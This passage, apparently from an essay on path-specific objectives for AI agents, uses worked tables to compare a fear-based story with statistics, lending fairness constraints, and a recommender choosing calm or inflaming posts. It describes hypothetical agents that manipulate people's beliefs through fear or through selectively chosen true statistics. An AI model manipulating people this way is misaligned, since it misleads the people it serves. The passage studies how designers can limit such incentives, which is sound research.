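| Clear statistics | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Frightening story | 40% | 10% | 15% |

An ordinary agent tells the frightening story. An agent that ignores all its influence on beliefs has no reason to prefer any message. An agent that ignores only its influence through fear prefers the statistics, because the story contains little evidence and gets most of its effect from fear.

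With the finer graph, the designer no longer has to say which beliefs are desirable, only which ways of changing them are acceptable. This helps because people who disagree about politics can often agree that lying is wrong. But the designer now has to observe how much of a belief comes from evidence and how much from fear, and Farquhar and colleagues already count the difficulty of observing beliefs among the limits of their method.

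An agent can also manipulate people through the evidence path. It could present only the true statistics that make the disease look common, and the objective would count the resulting influence as information. Ignoring influence through fear can also discount legitimate warnings, such as a fire alarm, which ought to frighten people.

Evidence and fear are also hard to separate when the statistics themselves are frightening. The evidence then affects beliefs both directly, which counts, and through fear, which doesn't. This makes the evidence a recanting witness, so experiments generally can't determine the score even if the designer can measure both evidence and fear.

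### Disputed paths in fairness research

Researchers in algorithmic fairness use the same mathematics to judge decisions about people. Carey describes a move from statistical requirements, such as equal approval rates for different groups, to causal ones. Counterfactual fairness requires that a sensitive attribute such as gender have no causal effect on a decision. Path-specific fairness forbids the effect only along certain paths, and researchers have developed algorithms that choose policies under such constraints.

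Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women. Of the 10-point gap, 8 points run through occupation and 2 come directly from gender. If occupation is an acceptable reason for a decision, the lender has to remove 2 points of the gap. If it isn't, because discrimination shaped who entered which occupation, the lender has to remove all 10. People who agree on the causal graph and the numbers can therefore still disagree about how much of the gap is unfair.

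People may also disagree about the facts. If 5 of the 8 points actually run through career breaks, which the lender's graph omits, allowing the path through occupation also allows a penalty for time spent raising children. This is another instance of the habit problem. Richens and Everitt report that some researchers doubt whether causal methods for safe and ethical AI are practical, because the models they require are so hard to learn.

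Separating the two disputes is useful for path-specific objectives too. Data can't settle whether habit is delicate, so someone has to decide and let others challenge the decision. Farquhar and colleagues likewise call choosing what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. When the dispute is about facts, the designer can compute the score under each plausible graph and see whether the choice of post changes.

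| Assumed source of the inflaming post's 0.4 extra later clicks | Calm post | Inflaming post |
|---|---|---|
| Anger alone | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Anger 0.1, longer sessions that don't depend on anger 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Longer sessions that don't depend on anger | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A cautious designer could let the agent show the inflaming post only if it wins under every graph. The agent would then show the calm post. If the inflaming post got 0.7 clicks immediately instead of 0.4, it would win under all three graphs, and the agent would show it.

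This rule makes the choice depend less on any single graph, but each additional graph can rule out more posts, including harmless ones. The rule also gives no protection against a variable that every graph omits. If all the graphs leave out a harmful habit and attribute its clicks to the post's own appeal, the rule will select the wrong post.
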